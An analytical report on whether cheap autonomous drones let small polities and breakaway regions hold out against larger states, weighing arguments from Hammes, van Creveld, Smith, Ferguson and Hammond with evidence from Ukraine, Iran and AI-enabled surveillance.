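# Cheap Autonomous Weapons and the Survival of Small Polities: Could They Hold Out Against States, and What Would Follow?

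## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Armed drones that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, often steered partly by software, now do much of the killing in Ukraine and in several other wars. They have revived the old question of whether small political communities can hold out against larger states. Do cheap autonomous weapons change the answer for a region of two million people that declares independence, or for a small country whose large neighbour wants its land?

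Before cheap autonomous weapons existed, small polities had mixed success in holding out against states. Slovenia, with about two million people, broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991 after ten days of fighting. Chechnya, with roughly half as many, forced the Russian army to withdraw in 1996 but lost to it a few years later. Since a small polity can survive without drones, the survival of one that has them does not by itself show that the drones saved it.

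A polity is any organised political community that governs people, whether or not other countries recognise it as a state. A small polity is one that has far fewer people and much less wealth than the state that threatens it, so Ukraine counts as small against Russia even though it has tens of millions of people.

*The drone revolution*, a paper on how politics shapes what drones achieve, counts rebels as successful if they deny the government effective control of territory, defeat its fighters or force them to leave. This report uses that as the meaning of "holding out" for rebels. A recognised country holds out if it keeps its government and most of its land. The same paper notes that scholars have done little research on whether drones can decide the fate of a nation, as opposed to a battle.

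### Three claims that often travel together

People who expect drones to favour the small tend to rely on three separate claims:

1. Cheap drones help whoever holds ground against whoever tries to take it.
2. Cheap drones help the smaller side more than the larger.
3. Cheap drones are within reach of polities that are not yet states.

Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, described a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold because Ukraine is short of soldiers. If that works for Ukraine, it presumably works for Russia on the land Russia has already taken. A small country that lost a province in the first week of a war would then find its neighbour's drones guarding it. A breakaway region would face the same problem if the central government still had garrisons in its towns. In both cases the weapons would favour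 the large state because it would already hold the ground.

Cheap autonomous weapons could also help the smaller side where they do not help defenders. Defense One's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) presents Ukrainian forces retaking territory with air and ground drones while risking fewer people. In that case the outnumbered side gained by attacking, because machines did the work of soldiers it did not have. The title was premature, since Russian drones were still hitting Kyiv in December, and how much credit drones deserve is disputed. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a discussion from the London defence institute RUSI, an analyst attributed Ukraine's improvement partly to drones but much more to combining them better with infantry and artillery.

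The Islamic State, a polity that no country recognised, governed the Iraqi city of Mosul and flew drones over it when a coalition came to retake it in late 2016. *The drone revolution* cites an American soldier who fought there and thought the drones gave the group a real advantage in watching coalition troops move. The group still lost the city to the larger coalition force.

Drones might favour both defenders and the smaller side, yet still be out of reach for a polity without a state's resources. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros in 2026 for nine million drones. That is about 3,300 euros per drone, and for a polity of two million people the same sum would be 15,000 euros per person. Buying a drone also does not guarantee being able to use it. When new limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, took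 effect in Ukraine in November, every mission that relied on the service reportedly failed within three days.

### Kinds of drone

An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers using its camera, usually into the target, which destroys the drone. A one-way attack drone has a longer range and is built to crash into its target. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed. Russia sought Iran's help with such drones early in the war in Ukraine and has since built up its own production. Interceptors are cheap drones that bring down other drones. A medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone, such as the Turkish TB2, costs millions of dollars and can circle for many hours, fire missiles and return. Armies also use drones on the ground and at sea.

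NATO sorts drones into three classes by weight, payload and altitude. *The drone revolution* treats the upper two as high- and medium-altitude long-endurance drones and puts all small drones, including FPV drones, in Class I. It adds that small drones cannot do the traditional jobs of an air force, such as long-range strike. It is therefore misleading to speak of "drones" as one thing. But a small polity has to worry about price, and weight is a poor guide to it.

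CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, shows how much the prices of similar weapons can differ. The Molniya, a crude Russian strike drone that civilian volunteers first assembled in garages, cost about $300 in its original form and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The Lancet, a factory-designed weapon with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia launched roughly 2,200 of the newer Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets. Even if every Molniya had cost the full $5,000, Russia would have spent about half as much on them as on the Lancets, for more than five times as many launches.

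### A ladder of autonomy

A weapon's autonomy is how much of the navigating, target-finding and striking it does without a human operator. Autonomy is separate from the type of drone, and a weapon can have a lot of it in one task and none in another. For example, a drone that flies itself to fixed coordinates needs no pilot but does not choose its target.

Three levels of autonomy are enough to describe how a target is chosen. The lowest is remote control, in which a person watches through the camera and steers until impact. At the middle level, a person picks the target and software steers the last stretch, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. The Molniya does this by following a moving shape that stands out from its background, but its software doesn't distinguish a tank from a tractor. At the highest level, a person sends the machine to an area, perhaps to attack a certain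 type of target, and the machine searches for and selects targets itself.

Governments and scholars disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The US Defense Department includes any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if someone is watching and could override it. A UN expert group has adopted much the same wording for lethal systems. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the American definition covers missile-interception systems and even landmines, which have existed for decades. Britain's Ministry of Defence defined the term much more narrowly in 2017, as systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had none. The American definition is more useful for a question about survival because it depends on whether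 a person is needed for every shot, and small polities are short of people. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists, civilian and military, by 2030, which is half the population of the imagined breakaway region.

In late 2026 most fielded drones were on the lower two rungs. Every mass-produced Molniya had basic guidance for the last stretch of its flight, so that rung was already cheap and common. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published in August, reported that neither army had used machine vision at scale for anything beyond such guidance.

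CSIS judged that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in 2025. Ukrainian examiners found modems in the V2Us they recovered that summer, so an operator may still have been involved in the early attacks. Those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone without an antenna killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator sent it towards the station and that it picked its final target, probably propane tanks, by itself. The evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in the story, but Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones. Ukraine was also testing target-selecting systems in Crimea.

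By 2 December Russia was striking Kyiv with drones that guide themselves, and Kryzhanivska wrote that some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator. Such machines still did not dominate the front when McAuliffe (2026) surveyed the field in September in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating at once within a few years.

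Official statements are little help in judging how much people still decide. Both armies say that a commander chooses among options their battle-management software offers. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that nobody can find out how far this is true, and that commanders short of time often do what the software suggests (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, republished by Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

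### The offense-defense balance, and why scholars quarrel over it

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. If the attacker needs *k* dollars for every dollar of defense, a polity that spends *D* dollars on defense holds out as long as the attacker is willing to spend less than *k* × *D*.

If the region of two million is breaking away from a state of forty million, and both are equally rich per head and spend the same share of their income, the state outspends the region twenty to one. The region survives only if *k* is above 20. The traditional rule of thumb, which counts soldiers rather than dollars, is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. A defensive advantage of that size would not save the region unless the larger state cared much less about the outcome and committed only a fraction of its resources.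 This does happen, because a war that threatens the region's existence may be only one of several problems for the state.

The three claims concern different parts of this inequality. If drones help whoever is holding ground, *k* rises. But the smaller side also needs *k* to stay high when the attacker has twenty times as many machines. A polity that is not yet a state may have trouble with *D*, because money does not help defend it unless it can turn that money into working drones.

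Scholars disagree about the offense-defense balance partly because they use the term to mean different things. The idea goes back to the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who used it in 1978 to ask when wars become likely. If attacking is easier than defending, each side has a reason to strike first, and even a government that wants peace has reason to fear waiting. Other scholars mean the cost of conquest, as in the inequality above, or the damage an attacker can do or threaten without conquering anything. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers how these meanings apply to computer attacks and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. On this view, it is better to ask whether a new technology shifts the advantage toward attack or defense.

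FPV drones make it deadly to cross the strip of open ground that soldiers call the kill zone, and so make territory harder to conquer. One-way attack drones make it cheap to wreck a city hundreds of kilometres away. A small polity could therefore become harder to conquer and easier to ruin in the same decade, and scholars would disagree about whether this favoured defence or offence, depending on how they defined the terms. The political scientist Michael Boyle, whose work *The drone revolution* discusses, expects cheap drones to make governments more willing to risk aggression and accidental clashes more common. For a polity whose existence is in doubt, the difficulty of conquest matters most, but the ruin of a city can force a surrender even when an army could not.

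### Why the question is also political

A polity that can keep an army out is not necessarily a state. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. Under this definition, people other than officials may use force, but only as far as the state allows.

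By Weber's definition, a region that drives out the central government's troops has ended that government's monopoly on force there but may not have established its own. If two militias and a foreign patron (an outside state that supplies weapons, money or protection) each control part of the drone fleet, nobody holds the monopoly, even if the front line holds. The definition does not require foreign recognition, so a de facto state, one that governs itself without wide recognition, can meet it fully, while a recognised government that controls only its capital can fail it. Drones may help a polity keep a rival's forces out, but they may also let a faction inside the polity act without everyone else's consent. Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, argued that European states grew out of war-making, which is one reason to think that a change in weapons could change what kinds of state survive.

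Writers on the subject take three broad positions. Some think cheap autonomous weapons let small polities inflict more losses on an invader than conquest is worth. Others expect large states to gain most, because they can build more of these weapons, replace them faster and afford defences against them. Sceptics of both views think patrons, politics and an army's skill at combining its arms usually decide these contests, rather than weapons.

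## The case that cheap autonomous weapons help small polities

People who expect these weapons to favour small polities argue that hitting a distant target accurately used to take an air force, and now a machine that costs less than a car can do it. Satellites and drones can spot an army gathering to attack, and the attacker has to move while the defender can scatter and hide. The defender also needs fewer trained people as software takes over more of the flying and aiming. Proponents conclude that conquest gets harder faster than resistance does, and that at some point a large neighbour will decide the land isn't worth taking.

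### Precision without an air force

An F-16 fighter costs around $30 million and takes years to learn to fly, as Patrikarakos (2025) noted in the British magazine UnHerd. A Shahed drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and can travel up to 2,000 kilometres, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*. They call the use of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers "precise mass" and expect minor powers and armed groups, as well as great powers, to manage it.

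Research for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites the trouble that Iran's drones had just given American and Gulf forces, which have better weapons. It uses this to counter the view, held by some people in the arms industry, that drones are what an army uses when it can't get anything better. Armin Papperger, who runs the German arms maker Rheinmetall, was dismissive of Ukraine's drones in March 2026.

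The Iranian case also supplies the most often quoted calculation, the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends to destroy something divided by what that thing cost the other side. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and the drone it shoots down about $35,000, a ratio of roughly 114. The American Coyote interceptor costs $125,000 a shot, which still gives a ratio of about 3.6.

Iran is an awkward example for small polities, though, because it has around ninety million people and was attacking a much smaller country. The United Arab Emirates has about eleven million, and by 2 March, shortly after the war began, it had counted 689 Iranian drones and 174 ballistic missiles aimed at it. Iran had the cheap weapons, while the UAE was paying for interceptors. Horowitz and Kahn write that precise mass could also help "the most powerful countries in the world" if those countries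 invest in it. Cheap precise weapons lower the cost of destruction for everyone, so the argument that they help small polities needs some reason why defenders would suffer less from them than attackers.

### Why the defender can hide

T.X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University in Washington, argued in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) that new technology is making movement extremely dangerous, and that attackers cannot avoid moving. Columns of vehicles give off heat, radio signals and noise, and they show up on satellite images that private firms now sell. Soldiers call such traces a signature. In a commentary the same year for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Hammes wrote that "if you create a signature, you will be attacked."

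A defender need not create a detectable signature until it fires. It can disperse its weapons among the clutter of towns and countryside, keep its crews at a distance from them, and communicate by cable instead of radio. It can also run lasers and jammers from the national power grid, while an attacker has to bring its own electricity. Hammes found that defenders have the same advantage at sea, where ships cross open water within range of launchers hidden ashore.

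He did not think technology could do this alone. Castles gave defenders the advantage in medieval Europe, and cannon ended it only after rulers had built governments able to pay for and supply them. Trenches, rifles and machine guns gave defenders the advantage again from late in the American Civil War until nearly the end of the First World War. Modern defenders likewise have the advantage only "if properly configured, equipped, and trained".

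The argument depends heavily on that condition. Hammes's own example of a defender that failed to meet it is the Armenian side in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region that Armenia supported. Azerbaijan attacked with modern weapons, the Armenian side defended with old ones, and Azerbaijan won. Hammes treats this as an exception, but a breakaway region is the sort of polity this report is about, and it is hard to see why the next one would be better equipped.

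It is also unclear how well a defender can hide. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, an essay based partly on visits to Ukraine, describes drone operators getting excited about a single Russian van five miles behind the front, but it also reports that both armies scarcely move in daylight. Defenders have to move too, though less than attackers, because they need food, ammunition and relief.

Hammes wanted small states to use cheap autonomous weapons for deterrence. Much like Jervis, he reasoned that leaders are less tempted to start a war when conquest looks hard. He had already applied the idea to the Baltic states in an article summarised on the blog Strategic Study India as *The Melians' Revenge* (2019). The title refers to Melos, a small island city that Athens destroyed in 416 BC for refusing to submit. Hammes thought that, for a modest investment, countries like the Baltic states could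 build a defence Russia would not want to face, especially alongside the forces of their NATO allies, which a region that has just declared independence does not have.

Hammes has since become more cautious. The title of his 2024 book chapter is a question, *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense?* After studying the fighting in Ukraine, he placed the truth "somewhere between the two extremes" of offensive and defensive dominance (Hammes 2025, *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense*).

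### Fewer people for each weapon

Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks machines can help an outnumbered side, though they don't replace soldiers. A NATO exercise in 2025 seems to show how much they can help. Ohio State University's *Cheap Weapons, Expensive Consequences* reports that ten Ukrainian drone operators neutralised two NATO battalions, probably more than a thousand soldiers, in less than a day.

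But those ten people came from the most experienced drone force in the world, and they faced troops who had never fought against one. The exercise is good evidence that skill matters a great deal, and it gives little support to the idea that a small polity can do without it.

Autonomy is supposed to remove the need for drone pilots. If it does, the gain could be large, because both armies in Ukraine hunt each other's pilots. Weapons that choose their own targets are still too rare to show whether it will. Even if they become common, they would shift the fighting from people to machines, which helps a small polity only if it is shorter of people than of money. That may be true of Estonia or Singapore, but it is much less likely to be true of a poor region fighting its own central government.

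### Insurgents gain by the same means

Hammes left wars between states and armed groups out of his 2021 article, but he had already warned about them. In *The Democratization of Airpower* (2016), he predicted that cheap commercial drones would change the character of such wars. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, he concluded that the balance was shifting towards insurgents, terrorists and criminals.

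In the 1980s Hammes worked with ten insurgent groups. All ten refused when the United States encouraged them to use advanced equipment, because they would not risk lives on unfamiliar equipment. Rebels mostly fight with what people around them already own and can repair. Commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents did not use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attacks until 2016. If the pattern holds, armed groups will get autonomous drones once hobbyists and delivery firms use them widely, and not much before.

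A government fighting rebels has to keep police posts, barracks and airfields open in known locations and drive between them. It can withdraw to fewer, stronger bases, but then it loses touch with the people it is trying to govern. As in Hammes's argument about small states, the hidden side beats the visible side, but here the visible side is the one holding the ground.

Drones would help a breakaway region while its fighters are in hiding. Once it has a parliament, a police force and a power station, it would be as easy to find as the government it drove out, and that government or a rival faction could attack it with drones.

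Hammes also expected more insurgencies to aim at redrawing colonial borders, as Kurdish and Baloch fighters do. He described these movements as loose coalitions, with no single leadership that a government could defeat or negotiate with. They would presumably also struggle to form a single government afterwards. He blamed American failures against insurgents since 1945 mainly on bad strategy rather than tactical problems. If he is right, better weapons for the rebels may change casualties more than the outcome.

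### Weapons that do not need a state

Drones fit into a longer history that the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld traced in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2000). In the year 1000, thousands of lords, towns and churchmen in Europe kept their own armed forces. Over the next nine centuries, a few of them absorbed the rest and grew rich enough to raise enormous armies. Then nuclear weapons made the strongest states too dangerous to fight, and their regular armies did badly against guerrillas in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Eritrea. Van Creveld expected many kinds of organisation to share control of armed force again, as they had in the Middle Ages.

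Van Creveld observed in *When the Drones Come Marching In* that some drones cost less than $200 and that non-state groups can use them and sometimes make them. In his view, drones had not won the United States its war against the Taliban or Israel its wars against Hamas and Hezbollah, but they had let such groups strike targets dozens, perhaps hundreds, of miles away. Matthew Petti describes the same change in Reason's *How drones went from tools of the powerful to weapons of the masses* (2026). Israel pioneered drone surveillance to root out rebels in southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah has been catching the Israeli army off guard with cheap attack drones since April 2024.

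Van Creveld's history weakens his point about drones, because if guerrillas had already been beating regular armies for half a century, they did not need drones to do it. He also overstates their success. He wrote that modern regular forces lost every time, but Hammes lists the Philippines, Thailand, El Salvador and Colombia among the governments that American help enabled to succeed against insurgents.

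Patrikarakos went further than van Creveld. He argued that gunpowder made war expensive, so governments centralised to pay for it. Drones reverse this, he wrote, and "the result is inevitable: greater independence for smaller, poorer, or less militarily capable states." His evidence was Operation Spider Web in June 2025, in which more than a hundred Ukrainian drones costing thousands of dollars each hit four Russian air bases and did what he estimated was $7 billion in damage. But the operation also took eighteen months of secret planning by a state of tens of millions of people, and few breakaway regions could attempt anything like it. By the end of the essay, Patrikarakos had softened his claim. He acknowledged that Russia can buy the same drones and has more money, industry and people behind them, and concluded that the dispersal of power changes things, "if not as much as David might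 have hoped".

### A civilian economy as an arsenal

In *Technological Asymmetry as a Force Multiplier*, published by King's College London, De Carvalho and Schneider (2026) argue that a poor country once had to give up growth to defend itself, but that the things that make an economy competitive now also make the country defensible. These include civilian drones, sensor networks, software and the people who write it. A drone that sprays crops in peacetime, for example, can be used in war. In their view, defence becomes "an emergent property" of a civilian technology base that the country itself controls.

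On this account, a defender deters attacks by replacing its losses quickly. An army that returns drones to service within 48 hours is better placed than one that waits 18 months for a new fighter jet, and an enemy has less reason to attack if it expects to achieve nothing lasting. Scattering workshops across a country also leaves the enemy no single factory to bomb. A 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution likewise attributes the advantage to fielding, replacing and adapting weapons quickly, and argues that a low price is not enough.

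De Carvalho and Schneider also note that a $500 drone can destroy a $10 million vehicle, a price advantage of 20,000 to one. This is a different quantity from the advantage of only twenty to one that the region of two million imagined earlier needed over its larger opponent. The 20,000 compares one drone that hits with one vehicle. It leaves out the drones that miss, everything else the defender has to pay for, and the attacker's own $500 drones, which can destroy the defender's vehicles just as cheaply.

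De Carvalho and Schneider claim that their kind of defence does not depend on scale, but their examples make this hard to believe. When Canada stopped selling Turkey the optical sensors for its drones, a Turkish company developed a substitute, but Turkey has more than eighty million people and an established arms industry. De Carvalho and Schneider distinguish between buying a drone, manufacturing it, and redesigning it every six weeks in wartime, and they think only the last makes a country sovereign. They also warn about foreign satellites, software and chips, and they call the approach "neither a universal solution nor a guarantee of security".

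### Who welcomes this and who fears it

Hammes was pleased that Estonia might deter Russia but alarmed that insurgents might drive out Americans, and he expected the same kinds of weapon to do both. The American columnist Stephen Kinzer, in *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy*, welcomes the change as "a gleeful moment for the underdogs". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, hopes to spread power by speeding up the development of defensive technologies, a programme he calls d/acc. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, worries in *The New Equalisers* about strategic weapons in the hands of "determined groups with modest budgets", and van Creveld wrote his post on drones as a warning to states.

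These writers largely agree about what the weapons can do, but they have different groups in mind. Those who fear the weapons mostly describe damage, such as a closed airport or a burning ship, while those who welcome them mostly describe independence. Evidence of damage is much easier to find, but it does not establish that the weapons can bring independence, because a group can close a shipping lane without being able to govern a town.

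### What the case depends on

| Argument | Supply | Skill | The enemy's reply | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammes on small states | Cheap weapons and commercial satellite images stay available in wartime | Troops can disperse and stay hidden | Attackers find no cheap way to move safely | Attackers repeatedly take and keep ground from well-equipped defenders at a price they accept |
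| Hammes on insurgents, for the Hoover Institution | Civilian shops sell what rebels need | Ordinary technical knowledge is enough | Governments cannot protect scattered outposts | Rebels with plenty of drones lose territory as often as rebels without them |
| van Creveld | Groups can make or buy drones without a state's help | Hobbyists can do the work | Defences against drones do not restore the state's lead | Armed groups control less territory as drones spread |
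| Patrikarakos | Drones stay cheap and on open sale | Pilots learn in days | Large states gain less from the same drones | Small states with many drones give way to their neighbours as often as before |
| de Carvalho and Schneider | Workshops keep producing under attack and blockade | The country has many engineers | The enemy cannot cut off chips or software | A country with a strong civilian technology base runs out of drones within months |

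Enthusiasts are most careless about supply. *David vs. Goliath*, a student article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, claims that no barriers to precision strike remain on any battlefield. Hammes estimated in 2021 that one plant with a hundred modern printers could produce 10,000 small drones a day, or about 3.7 million a year. Ukraine makes about four million a year, according to Ohio State University, and its arms industry runs at 60 percent of capacity for lack of money. Printers do not make motors, batteries or chips, so a polity with such a plant could still be unable to build drones under a blockade.

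In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) accepts that armies with drones now wear down armies without them, but he adds that nobody has a sound doctrine for wars in which every side has them. Much of the evidence that drones help small polities comes from early adopters, whose advantage lasts only until their enemies catch up.

A larger enemy can also decide to accept the losses. A commentary for RSIS (2023) pointed out that small states lack the territory to retreat across while they wait for an attacker to tire. Outside an alliance, they may also lack the stocks of munitions. Analysts at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) doubt that the threat of losses deters a government that accepts heavy casualties and is willing to attack civilians in return. They also doubt that it stops an occupation that advances a little at a time, since no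 single step is worth a war.

Lasers are the most likely technical surprise. Hammes thought they would strengthen the defence, because the defender can draw on the power grid. The American economics writer Noah Smith reports in *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* that many people hope lasers will clear the sky of drones and let armies manoeuvre again, though the Ukrainian drone-maker he quotes is highly sceptical. Which view is right depends largely on whether a moving column can carry enough power to protect itself with lasers.

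## The case that they strengthen large states

Long before drones, the AK-47 rifle gave weak fighters a cheap, deadly weapon. Noah Smith thought it protected ordinary people mainly because somebody had to carry it. In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014), an essay for the business site Quartz, he predicted that armed robots would end that protection. Other writers who expect large states to gain point to the size of those states' industries, or to their growing ability to watch their own citizens. Any of these arguments could fail without weakening the others.

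### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Smith's account starts around 1400, when the most dangerous man on a battlefield was a mounted nobleman who had trained all his life. Guns then let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot him off his horse, so a ruler who wanted to win wars had to motivate large numbers of ordinary people. Smith called the centuries that followed the age of "People Power". He acknowledged that Stalin and Mao used this power to build tyrannies, but he thought even they had to keep winning people over, and that their regimes softened once people turned against them.

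Guns also helped the weak hold out against foreign armies. Tanks and bombers can destroy infantry, but they cost so much that a rich country tires of a long war against riflemen. Smith gave the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as examples.

Smith expected this to change once robot forces cost less than infantry "at any scale". A government could then fight rebels without recruits or public support, and repression would keep getting cheaper. He pointed to Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments depend more on oil and gas than on their people's work and already spend heavily to prevent revolt. Economists call the damage such wealth does to a country the resource curse. Smith wrote that America and Europe would have the same problem if robots did most of the work as well as the fighting.

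In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei points out that soldiers and police can refuse orders. He worries that a handful of people could one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which supplies American defence and intelligence agencies. Iran's government had no drone army when millions rose against it in January 2026. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. A government that brings in foreigners to shoot its citizens may doubt that enough of its own men will do it, and armed machines would remove that doubt.

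The imagined region of two million has its best hope of holding out if a state twenty times richer commits only a fraction of its wealth to the fight. But governments find it harder to explain the deaths of conscripts than the loss of drones, so a state that fights with machines might commit more and keep going for longer.

In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith called his prediction "utterly vindicated". He was right about the weapons, since drones now cause most of the daily casualties in Ukraine. But his political prediction depends on machines replacing soldiers altogether, which hasn't happened. In May 2026 Smith wrote that holding territory still required soldiers, who hid in dugouts for months, alone or in tiny groups. Repression will probably require people for even longer, because somebody has to search houses and make arrests.

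Smith's argument also does not show that autonomous weapons would strengthen large states. He warned of "Robot Lords", rich people living in gated compounds behind private robot armies, and a compound with its own army is a small polity. If money can buy an army that needs no soldiers, an emirate of a million people could gain more from the change than a poor country of a hundred million.

### Factories, chips and data

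Scale could close the gap. Smith expects war to use more equipment and fewer people. If neither side can break through, he thinks the only way to win may be to produce more drones than the enemy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone-maker, told Smith that China could build a thousand FPV drones for every one that Ukraine built in 2025.

Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor and documentary director, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that it is "flatly wrong" to conclude from the Iran war that drones favour smaller countries. He expects drone warfare to consolidate as the early internet did, when many small firms gave way to a few giants, with AI models running in large data centres taking control of enormous drone fleets. No human staff can manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, he argues, and people react too slowly to stop ten thousand drones arriving together.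 A polity without such AI could then neither mount an attack of that size nor survive one.

Amodei makes a more extreme version of this argument, in which only AI of similar power can defend against very powerful AI. He fears that the leading country could pull away from everyone else, because each generation of AI can help build the next. If so, even a well-armed small polity would survive only under the protection of a country that had such AI.

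Ferguson lists four things that will determine military power, leaving nuclear weapons aside:

- the capacity to manufacture drones
- AI and the infrastructure to run it
- data for training military AI
- the political and organisational ability to use all of these

Large states have an obvious advantage in manufacturing and infrastructure, but less of one in military training data or in political and organisational ability. Ferguson thinks Ukraine has the best military training data in the world, while China, which last fought a war in 1979, has little. He suspects that political and organisational ability matters most, and his ranking of it does not closely follow size. He rates Russia and Western Europe so badly that he names them as the losers of the new era.

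Ferguson also expects cheap chips to put powerful AI inside every drone, so that jamming its communications does less harm. This could help small polities too, because a drone that can operate without a link to its base can also operate without a data centre during the battle. Training the software would still require a data centre, and a large state could coordinate its drones better. But a small polity might copy the software, since Ferguson accepts that capable open models are already too widespread to control.

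Both wars Ferguson discusses have gone badly for the larger side, which is awkward for his argument. He writes that Ukraine is prevailing "only because of Russia's incompetence and inferior AI technology", and he blames an obsolete American military for the failure against Iran. He may be right about both, but if dysfunction explains every defeat of a large state, no war could count against his theory. Testing it would require judging how well a state was organised before the fighting started. Ferguson believes that a modernised American force could have covered Iran's coast with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, but he concedes that the United States can't do anything close to this now. He has also invested in AI through six venture funds and shares in companies such as Nvidia, and some of those companies would benefit if governments took his advice.

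### Finding a rebellion before it can arm

Rebels have to recruit, raise money, buy weapons and practise before they can fight. Drones give them little protection at this stage, and a government that detected the preparations might never have to fight a drone war. In the past, governments could not afford to hire enough people to watch everyone.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers what happens when surveillance becomes easier in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays. He cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI could make it much easier still to monitor officials, and citizens too. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments,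 and Free Societies*, give the example of security cameras. Police now look through the footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI model could analyse it continuously. Amodei imagines a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that this can work on a whole population, because real threats are rare. Suppose that ten people in a million are dangerous and a model is 99 percent accurate. It will find nearly all ten, but it will also flag about ten thousand innocent people. If the police follow up every alert, they waste their time and make enemies, and if they ignore the alerts, the system is useless. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can fix this problem.

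That conclusion is too strong. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the model would flag only about a hundred innocent people. A rebellion also involves more than ten people. If two thousand of the million were preparing one, about one in six of the people flagged by even the 99 percent model would actually be preparing one. A ruthless government might arrest everyone flagged.

Their other objections are harder to answer. People who know they are under surveillance leave their phones at home or talk in code, so the patterns a model learned from their earlier behavior become misleading. Local officials report whatever their superiors want to hear, and the model learns from those reports. Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code, but they did not stop the 2026 uprising from reaching all 31 provinces.

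Still, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the state already suspects. Separatist movements often have public leaders and a known home region, so surveillance would probably work better against them than against a spontaneous crowd. It would be much less effective against a small country that already governs itself, because its neighbour's police can't watch its streets or demand its phone records.

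### Hammond's choice between surveillance and collapse

Hammond leaves open whether large states will succeed in using these tools. In the opening essay of *AI and Leviathan*, he asks readers to imagine that everybody suddenly owns cheap glasses that see through walls. A society could get used to having no privacy, shield its buildings, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses and punish violators. He argues that AI will likewise give individuals new ways to intrude on and harm one another, and that people will want protection.

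Hammond thinks AI puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between two outcomes. In one, governments fail to adapt, and the country breaks up into territories run by newer organisations. In the other, an AI Leviathan keeps order through Chinese-style surveillance. The word "Leviathan" comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people need an all-powerful ruler to save them from each other.

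He thinks collapse is the more likely outcome for liberal governments. Constitutional rights stop them from using the most intrusive tools, while private companies face fewer limits and adopt AI faster. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments try to see more while people use AI to hide behind opaque financial structures and false identities.

Hammond describes his forecast for the 2040s as informed speculation. In it, countries are police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with digital governments like Estonia's. The United States escapes outright failure only because parts of it have become well-run, largely self-governing cities. Strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

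Estonia, which has well under two million people, is Hammond's model of success, and the United States is his example of near failure. The difference between them is state capacity, a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its rules. His forecast therefore implies that a small country with a competent government would do fairly well, but that a rebel territory that cannot collect taxes would do badly, whatever drones it has.

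Hammond also doubts that a world of tiny jurisdictions would last. He was an anarchist as a teenager, but came to believe that small territories without a state above them would be easy to conquer, and that they would merge, agree on common laws and make alliances until they looked like states again. He accepts that AI might change this by making it easier for small groups to organise themselves.

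### Sims on a strong core and a broken periphery

Stephen Sims, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, expects both of Hammond's outcomes, in different parts of the world. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (Sims 2026), an essay in The New Atlantis, starts with the idea that distance used to protect states. An invader grew weaker as it advanced, as Napoleon found in Russia, and a base or power station far from the border was fairly safe. Sims thinks Operation Spider Web, for which Ukraine hid its drones in trucks, showed that distance no longer protects states. Less than two weeks later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites before its bombers arrived.

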